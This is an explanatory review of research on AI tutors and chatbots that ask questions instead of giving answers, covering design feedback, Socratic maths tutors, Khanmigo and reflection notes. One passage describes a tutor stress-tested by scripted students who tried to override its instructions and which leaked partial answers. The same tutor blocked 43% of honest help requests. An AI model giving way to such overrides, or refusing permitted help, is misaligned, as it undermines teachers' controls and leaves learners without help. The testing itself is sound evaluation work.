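To see how people respond, Ahn and colleagues recruited students, researchers and professionals who make visualisations. Each participant brought one of their visualisations and discussed the same question about it with both DesignMentor and ChatGPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Each conversation lasted up to ten minutes, and the researchers varied which chatbot came first.

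Conversations with DesignMentor averaged 6.2 turns, twice as many as with ChatGPT. Users also answered far more questions, but DesignMentor asked far more. Requests for information made up 8.1% of users' utterances with DesignMentor, compared with 19.3% with ChatGPT. The researchers interpret this as a sign that users had to dig less for useful feedback, but DesignMentor's questions may also have left users less time to ask their own.

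After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on 16 aspects, each on a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of the averages:

| Aspect | DesignMentor | ChatGPT-4o | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of one's own design decisions | 4.16 | 2.92 | < 0.001 |
| Clarifying goals | 4.28 | 3.32 | < 0.01 |
| Critique of the current design | 4.24 | 3.64 | < 0.05 |
| Encouragement and motivation | 4.12 | 3.56 | < 0.05 |
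| Identifying next steps | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.67 |
| Mental effort required | 2.92 | 2.40 | 0.11 |
| Frustration | 2.40 | 2.16 | 0.50 |

With 16 comparisons, one or two of the weaker differences could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in awareness. The awareness result is the experiment's best evidence for premise 3, because participants felt the conversation had made them look at their own decisions.

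However, participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. The chatbots were labelled only as Version A and Version B, but DesignMentor introduces itself as a design mentor, says it will clarify the user's goals, and names its methods as it uses them. A survey question about whether the chatbot clarified the user's goals therefore partly measures whether the user noticed that announcement.

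DesignMentor may have been more tiring to use, even though the difference in effort was not statistically significant. Participants rated it about half a point more demanding, and an experiment this small would miss a true difference of that size more than half the time. Ahn and colleagues describe the extra effort as something deeper engagement requires. If premise 3 is right, DesignMentor should take some extra effort, because users are doing work that the chatbot would otherwise do.

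The transcripts suggest that the experiment tested articulation much more than reflection. The researchers counted only six times across all the conversations when DesignMentor got users to compare their decisions with alternatives, so at least three-quarters of the conversations contained no prompted reflection of this kind. Reflection comes in the last phase, and many users probably ran out of time before they reached it.

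### Did participants think or just agree?

Interviews after the conversations give some idea of how the questions affected participants. One participant had plotted the pandemic's effect on three groups' engagement over time. DesignMentor asked what difficulties she expected, and later pointed out that the shared vertical scale made the groups hard to compare. She worked out the solution herself, deciding to give each group its own scale so that the trends in the two smaller groups would be visible.

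A second case is less clear. A participant had used violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution, for rating-scale survey answers. ChatGPT advised keeping them. DesignMentor asked whether a violin plot was the right choice for such data in a paper, explained why stacked bars make comparison easier, and added that academic papers often use them. He switched, and said that the process had made the decision easy. He may have understood the argument and found it convincing, but the question was leading, and the decision may also have been easy because the assistant had done most of the thinking.

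A third participant had worked on a visualisation of touch signals for over a year and felt he had exhausted his ideas with ordinary chatbots. DesignMentor suggested the general principle of showing how relevant and reliable each result is, which led him to display keyword frequency. He called the idea simple but said he hadn't thought of it. The hint worked as intended, because he took the last step himself. However, researchers are most likely to pick out cases like this from the interviews, so it doesn't show how often hints succeed.

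### Preference and the stage of the work

Ahn and colleagues also asked participants which chatbot they preferred and how far along their visualisation was. All participants still exploring ideas preferred DesignMentor, as did 90.9% of those developing a design. But 63.6% of those evaluating a design they had already developed preferred ChatGPT. Preference was statistically significantly associated with stage (p = 0.006).

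These percentages represent very few people. They are consistent with 10 of 11 people developing a design and 7 of 11 evaluating one, which would leave only two or three exploring. Such small groups also make the significance test unreliable, although a gap as wide as the one between developing and evaluating is unlikely to be pure chance.

The pattern may arise because people evaluating a design have already done most of the reasoning. If they know who the chart is for and why they chose it, explaining this to a chatbot takes time without making them think much. One participant said that explaining everything "felt like a waste of time" and that such discussions belonged with teammates while a design was still in progress. A designer who has not settled on a purpose would gain more from being asked about it.

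Experience may affect users' preferences too. Most students (87.5%) and novices (80%) preferred DesignMentor, whereas advanced and expert users slightly preferred ChatGPT. The differences by experience and by job were not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule them out. Experts may also be more likely to bring finished work, and the researchers did not separate the effect of experience from the effect of bringing finished work.

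The overall preference for DesignMentor is some evidence for premise 5, because people often dislike methods that make them work harder. But the participants were study volunteers who had to deal with the questions for only ten minutes.

### Errors and missing tests

The paper contains several errors that limit how far readers can rely on its numbers. It reports 24 participants in some places and 25 in others. The average awareness rating of 4.16 is possible with 25 whole-number ratings but not with 24, so the survey results may include someone missing from the list of participants.

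A more serious problem is that some counts of DesignMentor's behaviour are identical to the counts for human experts in the team's earlier analysis. These include the number of hints and all six counts for explaining its reasoning, generalising, giving examples, and affirming, supporting and checking with the user. ChatGPT's counts for the same six behaviours are identical in the two analyses. Somebody probably copied the old figures into the new table by mistake, so these figures are not evidence of how DesignMentor behaved.

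An appendix lists the advice each participant got, but from about the thirteenth participant on, much of it doesn't fit the chart described. For example, the violin plots of survey answers are listed beside advice attributed to ChatGPT about performance indicators on a dashboard. This makes it hard to check the researchers' claim that DesignMentor gave more advice about what a chart should show and why, while ChatGPT's advice was mostly about colours, labels and other visual details. Ahn and colleagues posted the paper in January 2026, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

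None of these errors obviously affects the awareness ratings or the difference in turns. But even if every figure were right, the experiment could not show that DesignMentor improved anyone's charts or skills. The researchers did not have independent experts rate revised charts without knowing which chatbot had helped, nor did they test participants later without an assistant. A fairly simple follow-up could do both by having designers revise their charts after the conversation for experts to rate, then critique an unfamiliar chart alone a week later.

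### Asking, advising or both

DesignMentor combines questions with hints, praise and a fixed structure, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023) separated asking from advising. The experiment in the later version of the paper uses OpenAI's o1-mini.

They asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance was more important for the next five years of their lives. Participants spent at least five minutes on the question in one of four conditions, with about 20 people in each:

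| | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| **No questions** | A blank text box in which to write down their thoughts | A chatbot that gave information and suggestions |
| **Questions** | A chatbot that asked clarifying questions | A chatbot that asked questions and gave information |

Raters who did not know the conditions then judged the participants' reflective thinking. The chatbot that combined questions with expert knowledge led people to reflect more often than did the chatbots that only asked questions or only gave advice.

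This helps with a problem from the previous section, that people say more about their reasons whenever someone asks. The chatbot that only asked questions did less well, which suggests that being asked isn't enough. Questions seem to work better when they draw attention to something worth thinking about. A person who has never considered how hard it is to return to a career after several years away won't start considering it just because a chatbot asks what she values.

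This seems to conflict with Bisra's finding that general prompts worked better than specific ones, but the tasks differed. Bisra's participants had a text that contained what they needed, and they could tell which parts they found unclear. Someone weighing up a career has no such text and may not know what she is overlooking. Designers who can't see what is wrong with a chart are probably in a similar position. Park and colleagues showed that people reflected more, but they couldn't show that people chose better, because a question about work and life has no correct answer.

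They also built Gradschool.chat, a chatbot that helps students and junior researchers choose a research direction, and collected 223 anonymous conversations with it. Users responded positively to about 65% of its replies, but most treated it like an ordinary chatbot and expected direct answers. Those who kept doing so engaged about half as much as those who went along with its questions, and often found it less helpful.

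The low engagement might mean that asking users for answers makes the conversation worse, or that people who want a quick fact ask for it and leave. Either way, it is less favourable to premise 5 than the preferences in the DesignMentor experiment. Visitors to a website can leave whenever they like, and many of these visitors apparently didn't want an assistant that asks them questions.

### Explanations framed as questions

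An assistant can also turn its own explanation into a question. Suppose someone reads that a new mayor's policies must have increased crime because crime rose after the mayor took office. The assistant could explain that one event following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Or it could ask, "If one event follows another, does that prove the first caused the second?", which leaves the reader to apply the same idea.

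*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches experimentally with 204 people, who judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. People who got questions recognised flawed statements better than people who got explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab, where the research took place, adds that the questions made people more eager to check information against other sources.

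The AI that gave explanations was always correct, so anyone who followed it would have got every statement right. Participants must therefore have rejected or misunderstood some correct explanations. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, people mostly accepted whatever the assistant told them. One possible reason is that people already have opinions about divisive topics and don't like being told that an argument on their side is bad. A question may be easier to accept because it lets them reach the conclusion themselves.

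This is stronger evidence for premise 3 than the DesignMentor ratings, because the researchers measured whether people judged correctly, not just how they felt about the conversation. But participants had the questions in front of them while they judged, so the improvement doesn't show that they would recognise the next bad argument unaided, which premise 4 requires. The task also suits this method unusually well, since a short question can point to the flaw in a single sentence. A question that did the same for a whole chart or business plan would be much harder to write.

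*Questions* (2025) extends the idea to professional decisions. It proposes a "reflection machine" that asks decision-makers about a pending decision, including any computer recommendation, and sets out types of question the machine could ask. The proposal is partly a response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some AI systems. A doctor who has to say what would make a recommendation wrong for a particular patient is less likely to approve it automatically, at least until answering becomes routine.

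The apprenticeship approach has also had a longer trial, in a ten-week online programming course for schoolteachers. *Prompt-Engineered Cognitive Apprenticeship for In-Service K–9 Teacher Learning*, a paper presented in April 2026, describes custom GPTs that took the teachers through modelling, scaffolding, coaching and reflection. In hundreds of conversation logs, the researchers found that learners often relied too much on the assistant when nothing constrained them. They also found that the model had a 14% error rate. Errors may be especially harmful in hints, because a learner can reason carefully from a mistaken hint and become more confident in the wrong answer.

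## Tutors that question instead of answering

Premise 4 is that reasoning when prompted improves how well people later perform without help. The DesignMentor experiment didn't test this, but some studies of Socratic tutors have. Most of them are about mathematics and programming, where researchers can remove the tutor and see whether people get the next problem right.

### A fence with a gate

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, gave people this problem. A dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*. One of the sides of length *x* has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fencing. What equation describes the fencing? The four sides add up to 2*x* + 2*y*, and the gate takes up 10 feet of that, so the answer is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

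One participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500, which leaves out a whole side. The tutor, a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant correctly gave 2*x* + 2*y*. The tutor then asked how a 10-foot gate changes the amount of fencing. The participant removed an *x* again, explaining that the yard didn't need that side. The explanation showed that the participant was treating the gate as if it filled the side. The tutor asked whether the gate filled the side or took up only 10 feet, and the participant then wrote the correct equation.

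The tutor worked in five steps:

1. The learner attempts the problem. The chat opened only after participants had submitted an equation, so they couldn't ask for help first.
2. Ordinary software checks the attempt. It accepted any equivalent form of the equation, and the language model had no say in whether an answer was right.
3. The model diagnoses the error, using the problem, the correct equation, a written explanation and the conversation so far.
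4. The model asks about a smaller part of the problem, without giving the answer.
5. The learner replies, and the software checks any new equation. If it is still wrong, the model asks another question.

The tutor withheld the answer until six replies had passed without a correct equation, then stated it and explained it.

Even this successful conversation shows how hard it is to withhold an answer. In its last question, the tutor also asked how to write the side's length "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening", which gives away most of the solution. The participant may have finally pictured the gate correctly or may just have followed the wording.

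### Giving too much away, or too little

Language models are trained to be helpful, and a frustrated student can often persuade them to ignore an instruction to withhold answers. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university programming courses that addresses this by ranking help on eight levels. The examples here adapt the levels to the fence problem.

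| Level | Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Encouragement | "You've made a good start." |
| 1 | Restating the problem | "You need an equation for the fencing, and the gate isn't fencing." |
| 2 | Pointing to a concept | "Look again at how to find a perimeter." |
| 3 | A question about the next step | "What would the perimeter be without the gate?" |
| 4 | The approach in words | "Add up all the sides, then take off what the gate saves." |
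| 5 | A worked example of a different problem | A solution for a yard with two gates |
| 6 | The solution with gaps | "2*x* + 2*y* − __ = 500" |
| 7 | The full solution | "2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500" |

For each reply, ordinary software sets the highest level the tutor may use, based on the student's record. It never reads the student's messages, so students can't raise the limit by arguing. Students who have mastered less get a higher limit. Another program removes solution code from the model's drafts, and a second language model checks risky replies before the student sees them.

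Pisan tested the system with scripted students who demanded the code, claimed that a teaching assistant had approved it, or tried to override the tutor's instructions. At first, about 77% of replies stayed within the limit. The tutor rarely gave a whole program under pressure, but it did give fragments and templates with a few blanks. When Pisan stopped it from writing code, it began to name the exact bug in words, such as which comparison sign to replace, and so still did the student's debugging.

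The tutor also made the opposite mistake. In the first test, the checks sent back 43% of its replies to scripted students who honestly wanted help, partly because the limit was too low for any useful hint about faulty code. Pisan counts this as a failure rather than a safe default, because a student who gets no help can open an ordinary chatbot. The final version passed on both measures, but each test used only about two dozen messages and no real students. The tests show that a tutor can withhold answers fairly reliably, but they did not measure whether this helps students learn.

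A tutor that never gives away the answer can still ask questions that the learner doesn't know enough to answer. To avoid this, it has to judge what the learner knows from a few short replies. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) found in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* that leading models did this poorly in sessions of up to 100 turns. In their example, an economics student and a business owner both ask about tariffs. The student knows the theory but not how governments use sanctions, while the owner knows tariff schedules but not the theory, so a question that suits one may be pointless for the other.

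Tutoring improved when a separate program chose the next topic and the language model only handled the conversation. But the learners were simulated, and the program was trained on simulated learners who couldn't progress on a topic until they had mastered all its prerequisites. Real people often learn in a less orderly way, so they may benefit less.

### Four kinds of feedback

Asher and colleagues tested whether the fence tutor helped 400 US adults who had failed an easier fence problem. Everyone practised on three problems: the one with the gate, one with internal fences, and one with two prices of fencing. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of feedback, then gave everyone five test questions without help. Three were harder versions of the practice problems. One had a side that needed no fence, like the problem participants had failed at the start,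 and a final challenge question combined several features.

| Feedback after each attempt | Practice time (minutes) | Harder versions of practice problems | Missing side | Challenge question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% |
| Equation, general explanation and diagram | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% |
| The same, plus an explanation of the person's own error | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% |
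| Socratic tutoring | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% |

The tutor led participants to the correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On harder versions of the practice problems, these participants scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) above the average of the two groups that got explanations.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that Socratic tutoring would teach people no more than explanations, take much longer, and feel more demanding in effort and emotion. Only the prediction about time was right. Participants with the tutor rated these demands 0.38 standard deviations lower than those who got explanations, and were less frustrated and more interested.

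The researchers predicted no benefit, so they are unlikely to have found one through wishful analysis. But the result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it depends partly on the poor scores of people who got explanations of their own errors. The tutor group scored only 6 points higher than the group that got the general explanation alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 100.

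The tutor made no detectable difference on the other two test questions. All four groups improved greatly on the missing-side problem, from 15% before practice to 64% afterwards, although none of the practice problems had a missing side. People who had seen only the correct equations did best on the challenge question, though perhaps by chance. The tutor seems to have improved the skills that people practised with it without making them better at setting up fence equations in general.

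Participants with the tutor also felt better prepared for the test than those who got explanations, by 0.52 standard deviations. That gap is about twice their advantage on the practised skills, and they had no clear advantage on the other questions, so some of their extra confidence may have been unfounded. Being led to the right answer is satisfying, and learners can easily forget how much the tutor guided them.

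### Was it the extra time?

People with the tutor practised about six minutes longer than everyone else. In that time, the other groups could have worked through nearly three more problems, and might have improved as much as the tutor group. Asher and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. They expect questioning to keep its advantage for people with many gaps in their knowledge, but they have not tested this.

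The tutor also differed from the other feedback in several ways at once. It made people try again, broke the problem into parts, responded to individual mistakes and was encouraging. Making people try again doesn't require AI, since a program can reject a wrong equation and wait for another.

Participants who corrected more of their errors with the tutor scored higher on the test, by 0.41 standard deviations per corrected error. People who understand more will both correct more errors and do better on tests, so this doesn't show that correcting errors caused the higher scores.

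A much larger trial, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence on the effect of extra practice. More than 6,000 middle school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, practised maths online for one class period of about 50 minutes. When pupils without AI made a mistake, the software showed them the worked solution. Pupils with AI could instead get a guided walkthrough that asked them questions about the steps. Separately, the researchers required a randomly chosen half of the pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. All pupils took a short test about a week later.

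Among pupils without AI, the three-in-a-row rule added 4.6 questions and 6.7 minutes of practice on the first exercise. Pupils under the rule were also much more likely to get three in a row right, but a week later they did no better than pupils who could move on when they liked. This suggests that another six minutes of fence problems would not necessarily have helped as much as the tutor, although some pupils under the rule may have guessed until they got three right by luck.

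Pupils with AI worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with AI scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the question that matched the first exercise, roughly as much as pupils gained from practising the topic at all. Without the rule, AI made essentially no difference to the later test.

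This trial comes closest to a direct test of premise 4, because it compares a ready solution with guided reasoning and measures unaided performance after a week. All pupils had the same class period, so the AI group did not get more time overall, though it spent longer on the first exercise. However, the 3-point gain is only marginally significant, and the estimate that combines both exercises is too imprecise to confirm it.

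### Using an ordinary chatbot afterwards

People who have worked with a Socratic tutor will probably go on to use chatbots that answer everything. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues examined whether the tutor changes how people use those chatbots, in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. For three lab sessions, a randomly chosen group of students had a tutor that answered their messages with open-ended questions. The other students had a tutor that rejected vague messages and requests for solutions, suggested better wording, and answered once the message was good enough. In the three-week project that followed, students could use the same course chatbot without either restriction.

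Of the 52 students who used the unrestricted chatbot, 29 had earlier used the Socratic tutor and 23 had learned to refine their prompts. Thirteen of the Socratic group mostly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the other group. Two of the Socratic group mostly sent vague requests to fix errors, compared with 8 of the others. Differences this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.017). Project teams with more students who sought understanding also did better in an oral exam than teams with more who asked for fixes. However, stronger students may both ask better questions and do better in exams.

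Yet the two groups had asked similar kinds of questions while using the tutors. Brender and colleagues suggest that Socratic questioning shapes habits that appear only later. Or the restrictions may have hidden differences between students, because the prompt tutor answered only when they asked in an approved way. Students pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged, so they may have learned little about asking questions. The researchers had no group that used an ordinary chatbot from the start, so they can't tell whether the Socratic tutor improved students' habits or the prompt tutor worsened them.

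The evidence on what students learned about robotics is weaker. The groups' gains differed only in the third lab, where the Socratic group improved by 0.72 standard deviations more. But that group had started the lab 0.52 standard deviations behind and finished only about 0.2 ahead. Because students were randomly assigned, the low starting score looks like chance, so the group would probably have caught up somewhat with either tutor.

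Students also rated the Socratic tutor lower for helping them learn and write useful prompts, whereas participants in the fence trial liked theirs. This may be due to what each tutor was compared with. In the fence trial, people without the tutor saw that they were wrong and had to move on, while the robotics students had a lab to finish and the other tutor eventually answered them.

### Two years of Khanmigo

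Participants in the fence trial talked to the tutor as part of the task. Pupils in ordinary lessons can often choose whether to use a tutor, as can users of commercial chatbots with an optional study mode. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied this choice in *One Click Away*, which followed pupils in 18 middle schools, also in Hamilton County, over two school years.

In each school, the researchers randomly selected one or two grades to use Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises and videos, during daily sessions for pupils who were behind. These pupils could also open Khanmigo, the site's AI tutor, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades continued with their usual extra lessons, which in most schools included other practice software.

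Pupils in the selected grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year on the district's maths tests over the whole trial, and 0.08 in the second year. The first year's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Not all pupils stayed in the extra sessions, and the researchers estimate that participating for the full second year raised scores by 0.14. Khan, who founded Khan Academy, focuses on the 0.14 estimate in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The organisation did not design or run the trial.

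That figure is a reasonable estimate for regular participants, but it combines the effects of the exercises and the tutor. Earlier research found similar gains per hour from Khan Academy without AI, so the exercises could account for the whole effect. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that Khanmigo added no benefit beyond practice alone. This may well be true, but the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the comparison relies on the earlier research.

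Pupils seldom used the tutor, so it had little chance to help. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages and exercise records for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these pupils, 96% had tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

Of the messages pupils sent, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% were off-task, such as asking for a joke. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

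Oreopoulos and Low recognise that the bare answers are ambiguous. A pupil who replies "60" to a Socratic tutor's question about an angle has done what the tutor asked, and may have reasoned carefully. But this can't explain why pupils usually sent nothing after making a mistake.

In the researchers' paraphrase, one pupil told Khanmigo to give the answer because the exercise was already marked wrong and there was no point in redoing it. That view is fairly sensible if the aim is to get through the exercises, and a better question from the tutor wouldn't change it.

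Like Khanmigo, an AI reading tutor studied in two districts had low use. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that most of the children hardly used it. Robinson, one of the researchers, said use never got close to the amount needed to find out whether the tutor worked. According to Oreopoulos and Low, having human tutors encourage the children increased use but did not improve their reading.

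Offering a tutor can also harm students' performance. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial with 2,379 undergraduates in which access to an AI tutor for their course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students also participated much less in the course's online activities, and the researchers suggest that the tutor displaced these activities. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit from assistants that instructors designed for their own courses. These included Socratic coaches in 19 classes, but also study tutors that revealed worked answers on request, so the benefit can't be attributed to questioning alone.

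### Stepping in after a mistake

Eedi, a maths platform used in some British classrooms, automatically opens a chat with a tutor when a pupil gets the first question of a unit wrong. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. After a mistake, some pupils got a written hint, while others chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM was instructed to help pupils find their own mistakes by asking questions.

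Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted before pupils saw it. They sent 76.4% of the messages with at most a character or two changed, often to remove an emoji.

| Support after a mistake | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second try came right after the chat and had the same answer, so it shows little about learning. The first question of the next topic is a better test, because pupils answered it before getting any new help. Those who had talked to LearnLM did 10 points better than those who had read a hint, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their 5.5-point lead over pupils with a human tutor is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

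These results are for LearnLM and a human supervisor working together. Supervisors rewrote or edited about a quarter of the messages, most often to stop LearnLM from exasperating pupils. One supervisor said it would ask pupils to think further about an answer they had just got right, when they only wanted to leave. Oreopoulos and Low point out that Eedi presented the tutor to pupils as human, which may have made them more willing to reply. Google and Eedi were testing their own products. Chatting also probably took longer than reading a hint.

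Set side by side, the trials seem to favour tutors that step in:

| Trial | How tutoring begins | Later unaided result |
|---|---|---|
| Fence problems | After every attempt, and continues if it is wrong | 0.24 standard deviations above explanations, minutes later |
| Maths in one class period | Guidance after mistakes | About 3 points above worked solutions a week later, if pupils needed three in a row |
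| Eedi with LearnLM | After a wrong first answer | 10 points above written hints on the next topic |
| Khanmigo | Mostly when the pupil asks | No clear contribution from the tutor |

Asher and colleagues argue that this difference explains why some tutors succeed and others disappoint. A tutor that helps only when asked depends on pupils noticing that they need help, wanting it and knowing what to ask, and struggling pupils may find all three difficult. Pupils can also ask for help before trying the problem. A tutor that appears after an error avoids both problems. The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial, which left students no better off than a textbook, also mostly waited for them to ask.

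The trials differ in too many other ways to prove this. The fence trial lasted about 20 minutes, and its participants were paid adults who took a test closely matched to their practice. The Khanmigo trial measured broad maths scores among pupils who were already behind, over months in which schools often cancelled sessions. Even an excellent tutor would probably have smaller effects under those conditions.

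Khanmigo's records also suggest that a tutor must do more than start the conversation if it is to intervene. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it, even after mistakes. Pupils could still ignore the chat and go on to the next exercise.

Whether a learner can move on without dealing with the mistake may matter more. Eedi gave pupils the same question again after the chat, and the fence tutor kept asking about the same equation. In the one-period maths trial, AI guidance seemed to help only pupils who had to get three correct answers in a row. That rule gave them a reason to understand what had gone wrong, but it did not help on its own, so pupils may need both a reason to think again and something useful to think about. Researchers could test this properly by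 giving every pupil the same tutor and randomly varying whether it starts after an error and whether the pupil may skip it.

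## Feedback that prompts users to reflect

A Socratic tutor decides how much help the user gets. Another approach is to leave complete answers available, show users how they have been using the assistant, and let them decide whether to change. Researchers have also prompted people to reflect on the work itself, such as a draft essay. For either kind of prompt to help, it must make people do some reasoning (premise 3), and that reasoning must improve what they can later do alone (premise 4).

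Prompts like these predate chatbots, and Maier and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, by Zheng in 2016 and Guo in 2022, that found moderate benefits when software helped learners monitor and steer their own learning. Both appeared before ChatGPT, so those learners could not have it do the work for them. But in Bisra's meta-analysis, asking learners to explain their own planning or performance had no clear benefit.

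### A note after every problem

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems, a task they took from Liu and colleagues, and then solve six similar problems without help. Most participants had an assistant that offered hints by default but gave the complete answer to anyone who asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. Some participants then also saw a short note about how they had used the assistant. A language model wrote the note from their chats, the timing of their requests, and the labels the offloading classifier had given them.

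Suppose the student from the earlier sections pastes (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 into this assistant and asks for the answer before writing anything down. The note below is invented, but its headings are real.

| Heading | What the note might say | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| How you used the assistant | "You asked for the full solution before you had written anything down." | To show her what she did |
| What that meant for your practice | "You read how to find a common denominator, but you didn't have to see that you needed one." | To connect what she did with what she practised |
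| Something to notice | "Before you opened the chat, did you have any idea what to do with the bracket?" | To raise a question that only she can answer |

The middle part matters most because it distinguishes following a method from producing it. The last part prompts her to judge which of these she can do. She has to click a button to confirm that she has read the note, but she doesn't have to type a reply.

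The researchers wanted the notes to inform people without telling them what to do. People advised to ask for less help might do so just to please the researchers, which would look the same as better self-regulation. The researchers therefore told the model not to give advice, praise or blame, and not to mention the coming test or whether an answer was right. They also ruled out saying that the assistant is more useful to people who have already written something down, because that implies advice.

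Participants could probably still guess what the researchers hoped for. Each note came with a bar that ran from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant", and after seeing several of these, many people presumably sensed which end the researchers preferred. The researchers were not entirely neutral either, since their instructions to the model describe bringing one's own work to the assistant for checking as behaviour that "these notes exist to encourage".

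### Notes and points

Maier and colleagues also tried rewarding participants for asking for less help. In the groups with this reward, a correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had asked for no help or only hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. In the other groups, every correct answer earned 10 points. The points were not worth any money.

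The researchers used a 2×2 design, so people with the assistant got the notes, the reward, both or neither. A fifth group practised without AI.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the complete answer | Test problems solved without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with notes | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
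| Assistant with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

To estimate the effect of the notes, the researchers compared the two groups that got them with the two assistant groups that didn't. People who got notes asked for the complete answer to a problem about 5 percentage points less often, and they solved about 5 percentage points more of the test problems. That is roughly one fewer request for a complete answer for every two people, and one more test problem solved for every three people.

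The main analysis gives these effects as odds ratios of 0.47 for requesting a complete answer and 1.51 for solving a test problem. The first looks larger than a fall of 5 points because it estimates the effect on a person with a given tendency to ask. The 5-point fall is an average that includes the people who never asked for a complete answer, about 60% of those with an assistant, and including them makes it smaller.

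### Breaking a run of requests

Participants who had the notes and the assistant were about as likely to use the assistant as those who had only the assistant. About two-thirds of each group used it at least once, and a little under 40% asked it for at least one complete answer.

After asking for the complete answer to one problem, people without notes did the same on the next problem 69.7% of the time, compared with 55.9% for people with notes. This makes sense, because a note can only point out such a request after someone has made it. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.04).

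The reward had a different effect. It clearly reduced how often people asked for any help, but the fall in requests for complete answers was not significant. Test scores were, if anything, slightly lower. People with the reward also found the work more effortful than people with notes did.

One explanation is that the reward made the assistant less attractive in general, even for requests that did not reduce the points earned. One participant asked for a push in the right direction to "easily earn 5 points", although a correct answer after a hint would have earned 10.

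The reward could also penalise harmless offloading. Another participant had worked through a three-step problem up to the last multiplication, then asked the assistant to calculate 18 × 21 and simplify 140/378. The classifier labelled this a request for an intermediate result, which halved the available points, even though the participant had planned the whole solution and used the assistant only as a calculator.

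Incentives may still work. In a simpler analysis of each person's average, the reward's effect on complete answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.0501). Rewards worth real money might have a larger effect, and a steeper penalty reduced requests for help in Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

### How firm is the result?

The evidence for the notes is promising but weak. Maier and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The p-values were 0.026 for requests for complete answers and 0.030 for test performance. Two-sided tests, which are more common, would give about 0.05 and 0.06. The 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios are 0.22 to 1.00 for complete answers and 0.98 to 2.33 for test performance, so the data are just about consistent with no effect on either. The simpler analysis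 gives firmer evidence that people asked for fewer complete answers (a fall of 1 to 9 percentage points), but not that they did better on the test.

Even if both effects are real, the notes may only have kept the assistant from lowering test scores, since people with notes did about as well as people who had practised without AI.

It is also unclear whether there was a loss to prevent. People who had only the assistant scored 3 points lower than people without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a 10-point loss to a 5-point gain, a range that includes the 6-point loss in Liu and colleagues' best controlled experiment. The assistant gave only hints unless someone asked for more, which may also have limited any harm. By contrast, most people with AI in Liu and colleagues' experiment said they had used it mainly to get answers.

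The experiment also can't show that people reflected. The notes did not detectably improve people's judgement of their own performance, and nobody recorded what people thought as they read the notes. Some may have asked for fewer answers because they realised they weren't practising, and others because they felt watched. Either reason would lead to more practice, but people who felt watched would probably return to their old habits once the notes stopped.

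The fall in requests may not explain the whole improvement on the test either. Across the groups with an assistant, people who asked for complete answers on 10 percentage points more of the problems had 32% lower odds of solving a test problem. Even if asking for answers caused all of that difference, a 5-point fall would account for only about half of the estimated improvement. The rest may be chance, or the notes may have helped in another way, such as by making people think again about the solution they had just seen.

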